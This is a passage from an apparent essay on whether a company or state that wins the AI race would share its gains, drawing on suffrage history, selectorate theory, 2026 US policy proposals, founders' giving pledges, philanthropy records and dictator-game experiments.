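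Germany fits the other half of the model. It had the largest socialist party in Europe, so the threat was lasting. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck built a welfare state while the landowning elite kept control of the government, and full democracy came only after Germany's defeat in 1918.

There are other explanations for why elites extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered for votes for women, but point out that Enlightenment ideas had reached Germany and Sweden long before elites there gave way. They also doubt that party rivalry explains Britain's 1867 reform, since the Conservatives who passed it lost the next election. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, think much of the elite may have wanted reform, because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on public services that growing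 cities needed. If they are right, threats mattered less, and a modern elite might also share power without being afraid.

### What the model implies for an AI winner

Citizens of a democracy can vote for taxes that make a winning company share its gains, even if it never pledged to, so they don't need to rely on its promises. An uncommitted leader in the United States is therefore less free to keep its gains than one with the same lead in a country without elections.

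But voting gives people power only if the government can still control the winner and has reason to obey the voters. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take the vote back and that revolutions always succeed. AI could weaken both assumptions. If surveillance gave a revolt in the example a one-in-four chance of failing, and failed rebels lost everything, revolting would be worth about 49 a year. That is less than the 50 people earn by staying quiet, so the elite would have no reason to offer them anything.

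Whether a winner shares may also depend heavily on whether its government still needs its people to work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that leaders who face a possible revolution sometimes buy off the rebels and sometimes suppress them by restricting free assembly and information, and that the choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government funded by taxes on workers loses revenue when it stops them from meeting and talking. One funded by AI, like one funded by oil, would lose much less.

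### Who a leader has to pay

The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow developed selectorate theory to explain why some rulers spend on everyone and others on their friends. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. To stay in office, a leader has to treat the coalition just well enough that its members don't prefer a rival.

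Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend, and a clean water system would cost all of it and be worth $100 to each citizen. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, handing out the cash gives each of them $1 million, and nobody gets clean water. If the ruler needs 50 million supporters, the cash comes to $20 each, so the water system is the better offer. The two offers are worth the same to each supporter when the ruler needs 10 million. A ruler can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, so a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate (the people eligible to join the coalition) gets less per person and the ruler keeps more.

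The evidence for the theory is mixed. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, districts where the president needed fewer supporters received more maize vouchers and roads, which the theory counts as private rewards, while districts with larger coalitions had better access to health care and more homes with electricity. But Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the original cross-country results came from a statistical mistake. The theory's developers had tried to separate coalition size from democracy in general, but their method attributed effects the two shared to coalition size alone. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy directly, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending. The apparent effects of coalition size may therefore come from other features of democracy,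 such as a free press or competing parties.

Under the theory, people outside an AI winner's selectorate have no claim on its gains. A foreigner can't vote in an American election, join the Chinese Communist Party's leadership or elect a company's board without owning its shares. Outsiders may still benefit by accident when a large coalition demands public goods that cross borders. If American voters made a winning company publish a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, doctors everywhere could use it.

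### What American politicians have proposed

American politicians and companies proposed several ways to share AI's gains in 2026, and the biggest came from Senator Bernie Sanders. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would give the public a half stake in the leading AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares to a national investment fund. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to taxpayers and on needs such as housing, education and health care.

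Newsday (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American, which matches the first dividend he predicts. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. The fund might pay almost nothing during the race and a great deal after someone won. Half of a $2 trillion profit is $1 trillion, nearly six times what the Windfall Clause would collect. The shares would also carry votes, so the public could block decisions it disliked, which the Clause doesn't allow.

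Other plans would tax the use of AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists an excise tax on the energy that data centres use and taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading advocate of taxing the industry. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend revenue from a token tax on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. A token tax would bring in money before any company made a profit, but it would fall on every AI company, including those that lost the race, and they might pass the cost on to their customers.

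President Trump has instead had the government buy shares in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since his second term began, worth about $30 billion. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and that stake was recently worth about $41 billion. In June 2026 Trump spoke of giving the public pieces of AI companies, though *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he has since ruled out nationalising the leading labs but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

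Some company leaders accept the idea. Roll Call quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which says that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently cuts the demand for labour, and that taxes on the companies concerned could fund it. OpenAI has suggested putting up to 5% of its equity into a public fund. Such offers are easy to make before a company has won, and they may also be a way to avoid larger demands, such as the 50% of shares Sanders wants.

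A law has become more likely since these bills appeared. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats still lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a public stake in AI companies, an idea Trump has said he likes, may be more likely than a new tax.

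In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but this doesn't show whether they wanted a dividend, cheaper electricity or no AI at all. In 2017, before chatbots became popular, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Just under half (48 per cent) were in favour, and about four in five of those supporters thought the companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it.

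Voters may prefer to stop the race, which would leave their country with fewer gains to share. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the bill little chance in Congress at the time, but says that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

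Taxes could matter even if the gains from AI aren't extraordinary. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI would have to be on the tasks it automates before the American government could fund payments worth 11% of national output, roughly the cost of a modest basic income. If the government captured about 15% of the income that AI earns for its owners, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If it captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. Full nationalisation would lower the threshold further, but by much less. These figures estimate what a government could afford and are not a forecast. They suggest that a legislature could pay for large transfers without taking over the winner.

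### Would voters send any of it abroad?

Sanders wrote in an opinion piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity" because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but his bill would pay Americans. The token tax would pay for American jobs, and Trump speaks of the American public as a partner. These politicians come from different parts of the political spectrum, and none has offered foreigners a share.

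Public opinion on foreign aid is the nearest guide to how much sharing voters would accept. KFF, an American health research organisation, polled 1,322 adults in February 2025 and found that 86% overestimated how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The average guess was 26%, and the real figure is about 1%. At first, 58% said the country was spending too much on aid, but this fell to 34% after the pollsters told respondents the real figure.

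This could mean that Americans are more generous than their government. In a 2010 poll of 848 people by the Program on International Policy Attitudes, the median guess was that aid took up 25% of the budget, and the median view of an appropriate share was 10%, ten times the real amount. But most people have little sense of how much 10% of a federal budget is, and someone who guesses 25% may say 10% just to mean "much less". The KFF result is better evidence because people reacted to the true figure, and a third of them still thought it was too much. People also give up nothing by telling a pollster that aid isn't too high, and few voters choose a candidate on the issue. The Trump administration made deep cuts to aid in 2025 while most of the public still had the amount wrong.

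Suppose the American public owned half of a winning company and received half of its $2 trillion profit in cash. If the public gave people in other countries 1% of this $1 trillion, the same share that the federal budget gives to aid, they would get $10 billion. That is about $1.27 for each of the 7.9 billion people who live outside the United States, compared with about $2,900 for each American. The Windfall Clause would collect more than 17 times that $10 billion from the same profit, and its distributor could spend the money anywhere.

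Some other democracies give a larger share of their national income in aid than the United States does. Norway gives about 1%, more than four times the American share in 2024, and has done so under governments of left and right. Voters can evidently support more generous aid for a long time. But Norway isn't in the race to build advanced AI, and the two countries leading it have no tradition of giving that much.

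Public ownership could even make outsiders worse off, because a citizen who receives a dividend from an AI company gains when it charges foreigners more. The government already has a similar interest. Under a January 2026 rule, the Treasury is to receive an estimated 15% to 20% of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). A government with shares in an AI company would also have a conflict of interest in regulating it, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026).

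Domestic politics sometimes helps outsiders, usually when a group at home gains from the gift. American food aid has lasted for decades partly because American farmers sell the grain and American ships carry some of it. An AI equivalent might have the government pay American companies to supply AI to doctors and schools in poor countries. The companies would lobby for the programme, and the recipients would get the service at less than its price, though they would have to take whatever the companies wanted to supply.

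### A democracy, a one-party state and a company

In a democracy, the public's claim on the winner lasts as long as the elections and courts do, but the winner can try to weaken it. Sanders complains that AI companies can spend money against their political opponents. A company with a windfall could spend far more than any industry has so far, and the amount would still be small compared with the tax. If defeating a tax of $200 billion a year took $5 billion in campaign money, a selfish company would gladly spend the $5 billion.

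Citizens of a one-party state cannot use elections to claim a share of the gains. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, but its Central Committee has only about 200 full members. Selectorate theory predicts that a leader who depends on such a small group would reward a few senior people first. But the party also worries about unrest, and the Chinese donations of 2021 went largely to ordinary people. This resembles Bismarck's Germany, where ordinary people received benefits but little power. The leadership can cut such payments when it feels safe, because no later election will punish it.

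Outsiders might do slightly better under a one-party winner in one respect, because its leaders don't have to defend foreign aid to voters who think it takes a quarter of the budget. They could give large sums abroad quickly, but they would choose recipients who were useful to them, and they could stop just as quickly.

A company's leaders answer mainly to shareholders, whose votes usually depend on how many shares they hold. If a founder controls most of the votes, the winning coalition may be a single person. Other shareholders have little reason to approve a gift, since they would pay for part of it. Employees can put some pressure on a company during the race, because rivals would hire them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its staff objected. After a win this pressure would weaken, since advanced AI could do much of the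 employees' work. Many employees also own shares, so sharing the gains would cost them money too. Foreign investors would receive part of the profits, but they would have paid for it when they bought their shares.

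## The case from founders' values: a winner shares because it wants to and can afford to

If a founder controls most of a winning company's votes, that founder largely decides where its gains go. Several founders of AI companies say they want to give away most of their money. Doing so after a win wouldn't take unusual generosity, because someone with a trillion dollars could give away most of it and still buy almost anything.

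### How giving gets cheaper with wealth

Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, which they call logarithmic utility. Under this assumption, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much satisfaction as going from $50 billion to $100 billion. A founder who goes from $100,000 to $1 trillion doubles her wealth about 23 times. Giving away a tenth of the trillion would undo 0.15 of a doubling, giving away half would undo one, and giving away nine-tenths would undo 3.3, leaving her with about 20 of the 23.

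Giving away a tenth of a small fortune also shrinks it by 0.15 of a doubling, so this alone doesn't explain why the rich would give a larger share. But a vaccine costs the same whoever buys it, so a tenth of $1 trillion helps ten million times as many people as a tenth of $100,000. If the founder cares at all about the people she helps, she has more reason to give as she gets richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that even a weak wish to do good would lead extremely rich people to spend almost all their money on doing good.

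Even a very weak wish to share can be enough. Suppose the founder values every additional dollar of help to strangers the same, but so little that she gives nothing until she has $50 billion a year for herself. When she earned $100,000 a year, she would have valued a dollar of her own 500,000 times as much as a dollar for a stranger. Few people would call her generous, yet if she won the race and received $2 trillion a year, she would keep $50 billion and give away $1.95 trillion, about 11 times what the Windfall Clause would collect.

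### Founders who never have enough

This result depends heavily on what the founder wants. The table compares her with two others, who are also invented.

| What the founder wants | Given away from $100 billion a year | From $2 trillion | From $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion for herself, then to help others | $50 billion | $1.95 trillion | $9.95 trillion |
| To give a tenth, whatever she has | $10 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
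| A project that can always use more money | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Many people today behave like the founder who always gives a tenth. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people very rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. The founder's gift would be slightly larger than the Windfall Clause payment on the same profit.

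The founder with the endless project is the difficult case. If she values a dollar spent on the project at 1 and a dollar given to strangers at 0.9, she spends every dollar on the project, even if she has two trillion. She gives strangers nothing, although she cares far more about them than the founder who kept $50 billion does. Real goals can also be endless. Elon Musk wrote in 2021 that he was accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary, and a Mars settlement could absorb any sum. Forethought also mentions people who want to own more than their rivals, or who want ever more copies of themselves running on computers. A state that measures its safety by its lead over other states has a similar goal.

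Forethought gives an extreme example in which a single ruler owns $100 trillion and values a dollar spent on simulated copies of himself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a good that everyone values. He spends $400 on ordinary comforts and the rest on the copies. Suppose instead that ten billion people with the same tastes share the money equally and can make each other contribute. Each person's extra dollar for the common good then comes with ten billion dollars from everyone else, so they keep $100 each and contribute the other $99 trillion. Weak generosity can therefore achieve a lot through a tax that binds everyone, but it achieves nothing when one person holds all the money.

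The argument that the winner can easily afford to share also depends on the gains going to a few very rich people. If 100 million households owned the winning company equally, a $2 trillion profit would come to $20,000 each. Most of them could easily use that money, so a board acting for them would have no reason to think they had enough.

### What OpenAI promised and what it kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter it promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also said that if a careful project with similar values came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

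When OpenAI set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. If those investors had put in $10 billion, they could have received at most $1 trillion. The nonprofit would then get $19 trillion if the company paid out $20 trillion over its life, but nothing if it paid out only $500 billion.

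OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In the example above, a 26% stake would bring the Foundation $130 billion from the smaller payout and $5.2 trillion from the larger one. The cap would have paid it more than the stake once total payouts passed about $1.35 trillion, so OpenAI gave up the arrangement that would have shared more if it won outright. Altman told employees in 2025 that the old structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

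The Foundation's 26% stake would still give it a claim on up to $520 billion of a $2 trillion profit, about three times what the Windfall Clause would collect. New share sales have probably reduced the percentage since the new structure began, when nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The stake isn't simply a gift from the people who run OpenAI, because a charity's managers can't legally hand its assets to private investors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. The Foundation owns so much partly because the founders chose to start a charity ten years earlier, when nobody knew whether it would be worth anything.

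### The Anthropic founders' 80%

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that the shares Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away were worth $112 billion at $83 each, the price when Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November. The founders hold a little over 9% of the company, so 80% of their stake would have a claim on about $150 billion of a $2 trillion profit. Adding the Public Benefit Fund's roughly 5% would bring the total to about $250 billion, more than the Windfall Clause would collect.

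The pledges aren't binding, though, and Canelakes reports that the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. They may not be able to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Anthropic's employees have gone further. About half of them take part in the matching scheme, in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they donate. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add $53 billion in matching shares.

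The founders can also give without giving up control. Anthropic will issue them a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast the special share's votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). This makes it easier for them to be generous with money, but it also means that the gift passes no power to anyone else.

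Dario Amodei's concern about wealth concentration is a reason to share that would be stronger after a win. Sataua quotes his January essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The warning expresses both a value and a fear, and each is a reason for a founder to give.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading developers have been vaguer about money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI could bring great abundance and that people would have to ensure it was distributed fairly, which he called more of a political question. He could hardly promise a share of the profits, since they belong to Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind has given away some of its work, including more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which are free online. But it restricted commercial use of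 the next version, released in 2024, which is more useful for designing drugs. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to develop medicines.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible. He meant that everyone should have a powerful personal assistant, and he contrasted this with a future in which people live on payments from a few centralised systems. He also said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta would presumably make money from the assistant, as it does from its free social networks, so most of this wouldn't count as sharing under the definition used here. But Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives.

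Musk often predicts a "universal high income" in a world where robots do most of the work, but he hasn't tied this forecast to xAI's profits. He registered xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, but the company dropped that status in 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

### What billionaires promised and what they paid

The Giving Pledge is the closest thing to a test of whether such intentions last. Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started it in 2010, asking billionaires to make a promise, not legally binding, to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* counted 256 signatories (individuals, couples or families) in 2025 and looked closely at the 57 Americans who signed in the first year.

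Among the original signatories still alive, only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away more than half their wealth. Thirty-two of the original signatories were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010. They would have had to give another $367 billion to meet their promises immediately. They haven't broken the Pledge, because they can still give in their wills, so the signatories who have died are a better test. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had given away half or more. The Institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and its count is inconsistent, because it lists eight who kept the promise and 13 who didn't, which makes 21. Some estates were also unsettled. Still, it seems that more than half of the signatories who had died fell short.

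The money also moves slowly after donors give it. The Institute estimates that the original signatories had given $206 billion, and that 80% of this went to private foundations, which typically pay out only part of their assets each year. Jeff Bezos, who never signed the Pledge, promised in 2020 to give $10 billion to fight climate change through his Earth Fund by 2030. John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, reports that the fund has spent about a quarter of it with four years to go.

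Some people have given far more without signing anything. George Soros, the hedge fund manager, never signed the Pledge, but Fortune (2026) reports that he has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984 and, by Forbes's estimate, has given away 76% of his wealth. Much of the money went to groups outside the United States. An AI winner could be one of the few billionaires who, like Soros, would share most of a windfall without a promise, though it is hard to say in advance which ones would.

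The giving of MacKenzie Scott and Jeff Bezos shows how much depends on the owner. When they divorced in 2019, Scott received a quarter of the couple's Amazon shares and Bezos kept the rest. She gave away about $7 billion in 2025 alone, while John puts Bezos's gifts of Amazon stock in 2026 at $629 million, less than 0.3% of his stake.

The richest Americans do not seem to give a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Ekonomim's *Milyarderlerin serveti büyüdü, bağış oranı düştü* (2026), a Turkish summary of Forbes's research, reports that the 400 richest Americans had given away 4.4% of their wealth over their lifetimes, down from 5% in 2024. Their wealth had grown by 21% in a year. More than 40% of them had given less than 1%. Forbes counts only money that has reached people or working charities, and its information is often a year or two out of date, so it may miss some recent gifts.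 But Forethought estimates that billionaires worldwide give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, so the general picture is probably right. A winner that followed this pattern would give away something like 5% of its gains, far less than the 97.5% that the founder with a weak wish to help would choose.

The Giving Pledge is also losing appeal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026), which draws on a CNN report, counts 96 signatories in the first two years and only four so far in 2026. Altman signed in 2024, and Musk and Zuckerberg signed early, but Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman have not. Shibu (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* that the investor Peter Thiel has privately urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw. A public promise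 is less reliable if other billionaires approve of breaking it.

### Andrew Carnegie

Andrew Carnegie came closer than almost anyone to doing what the optimistic argument predicts. He sold his steel company in 1901 for $480 million, of which about $225 million was his. By his death in 1919 he had given away some $350 million, around 90% of his fortune, and his will left most of the rest to charity. The law didn't require him to give any of it away, but he had written in an 1889 essay that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and keeping his fortune would have been embarrassing after that.

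But in 1868, when he was 33, Carnegie wrote a private note planning to retire within about two years, live on $50,000 a year and spend the surplus on good causes. He didn't sell his company until 32 years later. In 1892, while he was still running the company, workers at his Homestead plant refused a pay cut. His manager locked them out and sent for armed guards, and about ten people died in the fighting that followed. Carnegie's later generosity did nothing for the people who depended on him while he was still competing.

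### Strangers in the laboratory

Experiments can show how much ordinary people share when nobody can make them. In a dictator game, a researcher gives one person some money and asks how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel, a German legal scholar, combined results from 616 versions of the game in a 2011 study. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all.

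The sums in these games are usually small, so it matters whether people give a smaller share when more is at stake. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined studies with different stakes and found that the share falls only slightly as the amount rises. Dwyer and colleagues (2023) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people. Most of that went to people they knew, and about $1,700 went to charity. This suggests that a windfall doesn't make most people selfish, though people they don't know might receive only about a sixth of it.

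Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) gave Dutch millionaires €100 to share with someone on a low income. The millionaires gave away about 71% on average, well above the usual result. This fits the argument about cheap giving, because €100 means very little to a millionaire. By the same argument, they would also give away most of their much larger fortunes, but few rich people do.

Unlike a typical dictator-game player, an AI winner would also feel that it had earned the money. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had students earn their stakes by answering exam questions. Between 70% and 80% then gave nothing, compared with fewer than 20% when the researchers handed over the money. When students had earned their stakes and the researchers couldn't tell who gave what, about 95% gave nothing. The whole world would be watching a winning founder, which should make her more generous than an anonymous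 student. But she would also have spent years working for the money and might feel that she owed nobody a share.

### How the race changes who wins

Giving during the race makes a company less likely to win it. Suppose two companies of the same size can each double every year by reinvesting all they have. If one gives away a tenth each year, it grows by 80% a year, and after five years it is 59% as big as its rival. The winner is therefore likely to have kept its money for computing power. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company that believes this has little money to spare for anything but that goal.

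A promise to give after the win doesn't have this drawback, and it may even help a company recruit people who want to do good. Competition therefore doesn't eliminate companies for promising to share later. But founders who make such promises without meaning them also benefit, and an outsider can't easily tell them from the sincere ones.

The race also favours people who can always use more money. Suppose a founder's company is worth $100 billion, and she can take a gamble with an even chance of making it worth $1 trillion or $1 billion. If she cares only about her own comfort and values each doubling equally, she refuses, because a hundredfold loss would outweigh a tenfold gain. A founder whose project can absorb any amount of money accepts, since the average outcome is about $500 billion. So does someone who wants to give away as much as possible. The people who reach the top are therefore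 likely to have very large ambitions, and it matters a great deal whether those ambitions include helping strangers.

### When investors or the state take over

Founders may lose the power to act on their values. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Investors also helped end OpenAI's cap on returns. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut this to $20 billion if it didn't restructure by the end of the year. According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

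Becoming a public benefit corporation gives a board some protection. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's offer because it was so far above the company's value. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered the public interest too. But this protection helps only directors who want to use it. Boston 25 News reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in choosing how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, and not outsiders such as a clinic in Malawi, can sue a company for failing to balance its duties.

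A government could also take shares that founders meant to give away. If Congress passed a law like Sanders's and took half of each company, the Anthropic founders' pledged stake would fall from about 7.5% of the company to less than 4%. The public would receive far more than the founders had promised, but most of it would go to Americans. People abroad have no claim on either the government's shares or the founders', but they might be better off if the founders still held the shares and gave them away as promised.

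### What successors do with the money

Even a sincere founder may not be in charge when the gains arrive, or may die before spending them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes how Anthropic plans to govern itself once most of its founders have left and their special share has gone. An independent trust, which can already elect a majority of the board, would have more influence, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile investor to take control quickly. The directors would still have to respect the company's public purpose, but they would not have to honour a promise the founders made about their own money.

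Buffett's children will soon show what successors do with a promised fortune. He promised in 2006 to give away more than 99% of it. Ekonomim reports that he had given $72.6 billion by September 2026, and he died that December with about $158 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Under plans he published in 2024, his three children must agree unanimously on which charities receive the rest. The law will probably require them to give it away, whereas it does not hold the Anthropic founders to their pledges, but the children can largely choose the purposes.

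Successors aren't always less generous. Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge*, reports that many heirs are pressing older relatives to give their fortunes away faster. A person who inherits a fortune may feel less entitled to it than the person who made it, as in the experiments with earned money. The risk of a less generous successor is greater for a state, since an American president leaves office after at most eight years and the next president may have campaigned against those gifts.

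### The donor chooses

Generous winners also decide who gets help and with what. Carnegie paid for about 2,500 libraries. Roughly a third were outside the United States, nearly all of those in Britain, Ireland, Canada and other English-speaking places. A town had to provide the land and promise to spend a tenth of his grant every year on running the library. Many steelworkers, who often worked 12-hour shifts, might have preferred higher wages. Carnegie thought a rich man should manage his surplus for the poor, "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves".

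Modern donors make similar choices. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, signed the Giving Pledge, but Shibu reports that he "amended" it in 2025 to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures. Anthropic chose not to make its fund a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but otherwise it decides where the money goes, and a country it overlooks cannot appeal.

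Private giving at the scale of an AI windfall would be a kind of government. A winner that gave away a tenth of a $2 trillion annual profit would spend $200 billion, nearly as much as the $212 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. A handful of people could decide which diseases to fight and which countries' schools to fund. Health ministries that relied on the money would find it hard to criticise the donor or refuse its conditions.

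Donors' tax deductions also reduce the public money that voters control. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that American donors can recover up to 74 cents in tax for each dollar they give. This may benefit people in other countries, because little of the American budget goes abroad, while donors such as Soros have spent much of their money there. A poor country might gain more from one generous founder than from 150 million American voters, as long as the founder took a lasting interest in it.

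## The case that an uncommitted winner would not share

A winner that fears nobody, needs nobody's vote and has no generous founder has no reason to share its gains. Some researchers think advanced AI will push almost any winner towards that position by weakening everyone who could put pressure on it. If they are right, the motives described so far will be strongest before the win, when there is little to share, and will fade as the gains arrive.

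### Nothing left to insure

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) briefly argues that agreeing to share before anyone has won works as insurance. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of winning the race and controlling everything, and its rivals offer it a guaranteed 20% of power and resources instead. Both are worth 20% on average, but most states would want the guarantee, since the first fifth of the world's resources matters more to them than the other four-fifths. If satisfaction rises with the square root of resources, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble.

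After the win, the winner has 100% and nothing to insure against, so keeping to the agreement would mean giving up 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it will no longer have an incentive to share power. They say the same about power within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but as it becomes clearer who could do so, those people will work harder to keep and extend their power.

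This argument rules out only one reason for sharing. A winner with no use for insurance might still share because it fears an attack or because its voters insist. The sceptics also need to show that AI frees the winner from these pressures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think it could. For example, a dictator with AI officials and an army of obedient robots would not depend, as dictators do today, on officials and soldiers who can desert.

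A winner's lead may also grow without any aggression. In one example, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one starts slightly ahead. It soon becomes about 20 times as large as the other, and one period later about 150 times as large. A leader could also collect energy and metals in space, where both are far more plentiful than on Earth. It could come to dominate other countries without taking anything from them, which would give them less reason to unite against it.

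MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason to make agreements early. They think a leader should want to offer one, because keeping 80% of an enormous gain is much better than having an 80% chance of all of it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, ask why governments and companies look after ordinary people at all. They give two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and people can remove those in power, by voting or rebelling. Their argument is that AI weakens both reasons:

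1. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. Companies offer high salaries because they compete for skilled staff.
2. AI that does most work better and more cheaply lets its owner turn money straight into labour. A company that needs a star researcher can run another copy of an AI one, and doesn't have to find or persuade a person.
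3. Governments then get most of their revenue from companies that own AI, and those companies get theirs from AI systems. Educating or supporting people no longer brings a return, so governments and companies stop paying for it.
4. People who don't work can't strike, and have little money to spend on politics. Once machines can fight, the government doesn't need people as soldiers either. They can no longer force anyone to support them.

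To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a child's schooling costs the government $120,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government collects an extra $150,000 and gains $30,000 overall. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government collects only $30,000 and loses $90,000, so a government that cared only about revenue would not pay for her schooling.

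Drago and Laine argue that rivalry between states makes this worse, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that didn't. They also think rulers share more when they need many fighters. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell after it spread. Drones would probably have the same effect as bronze, since a few people could own them all.

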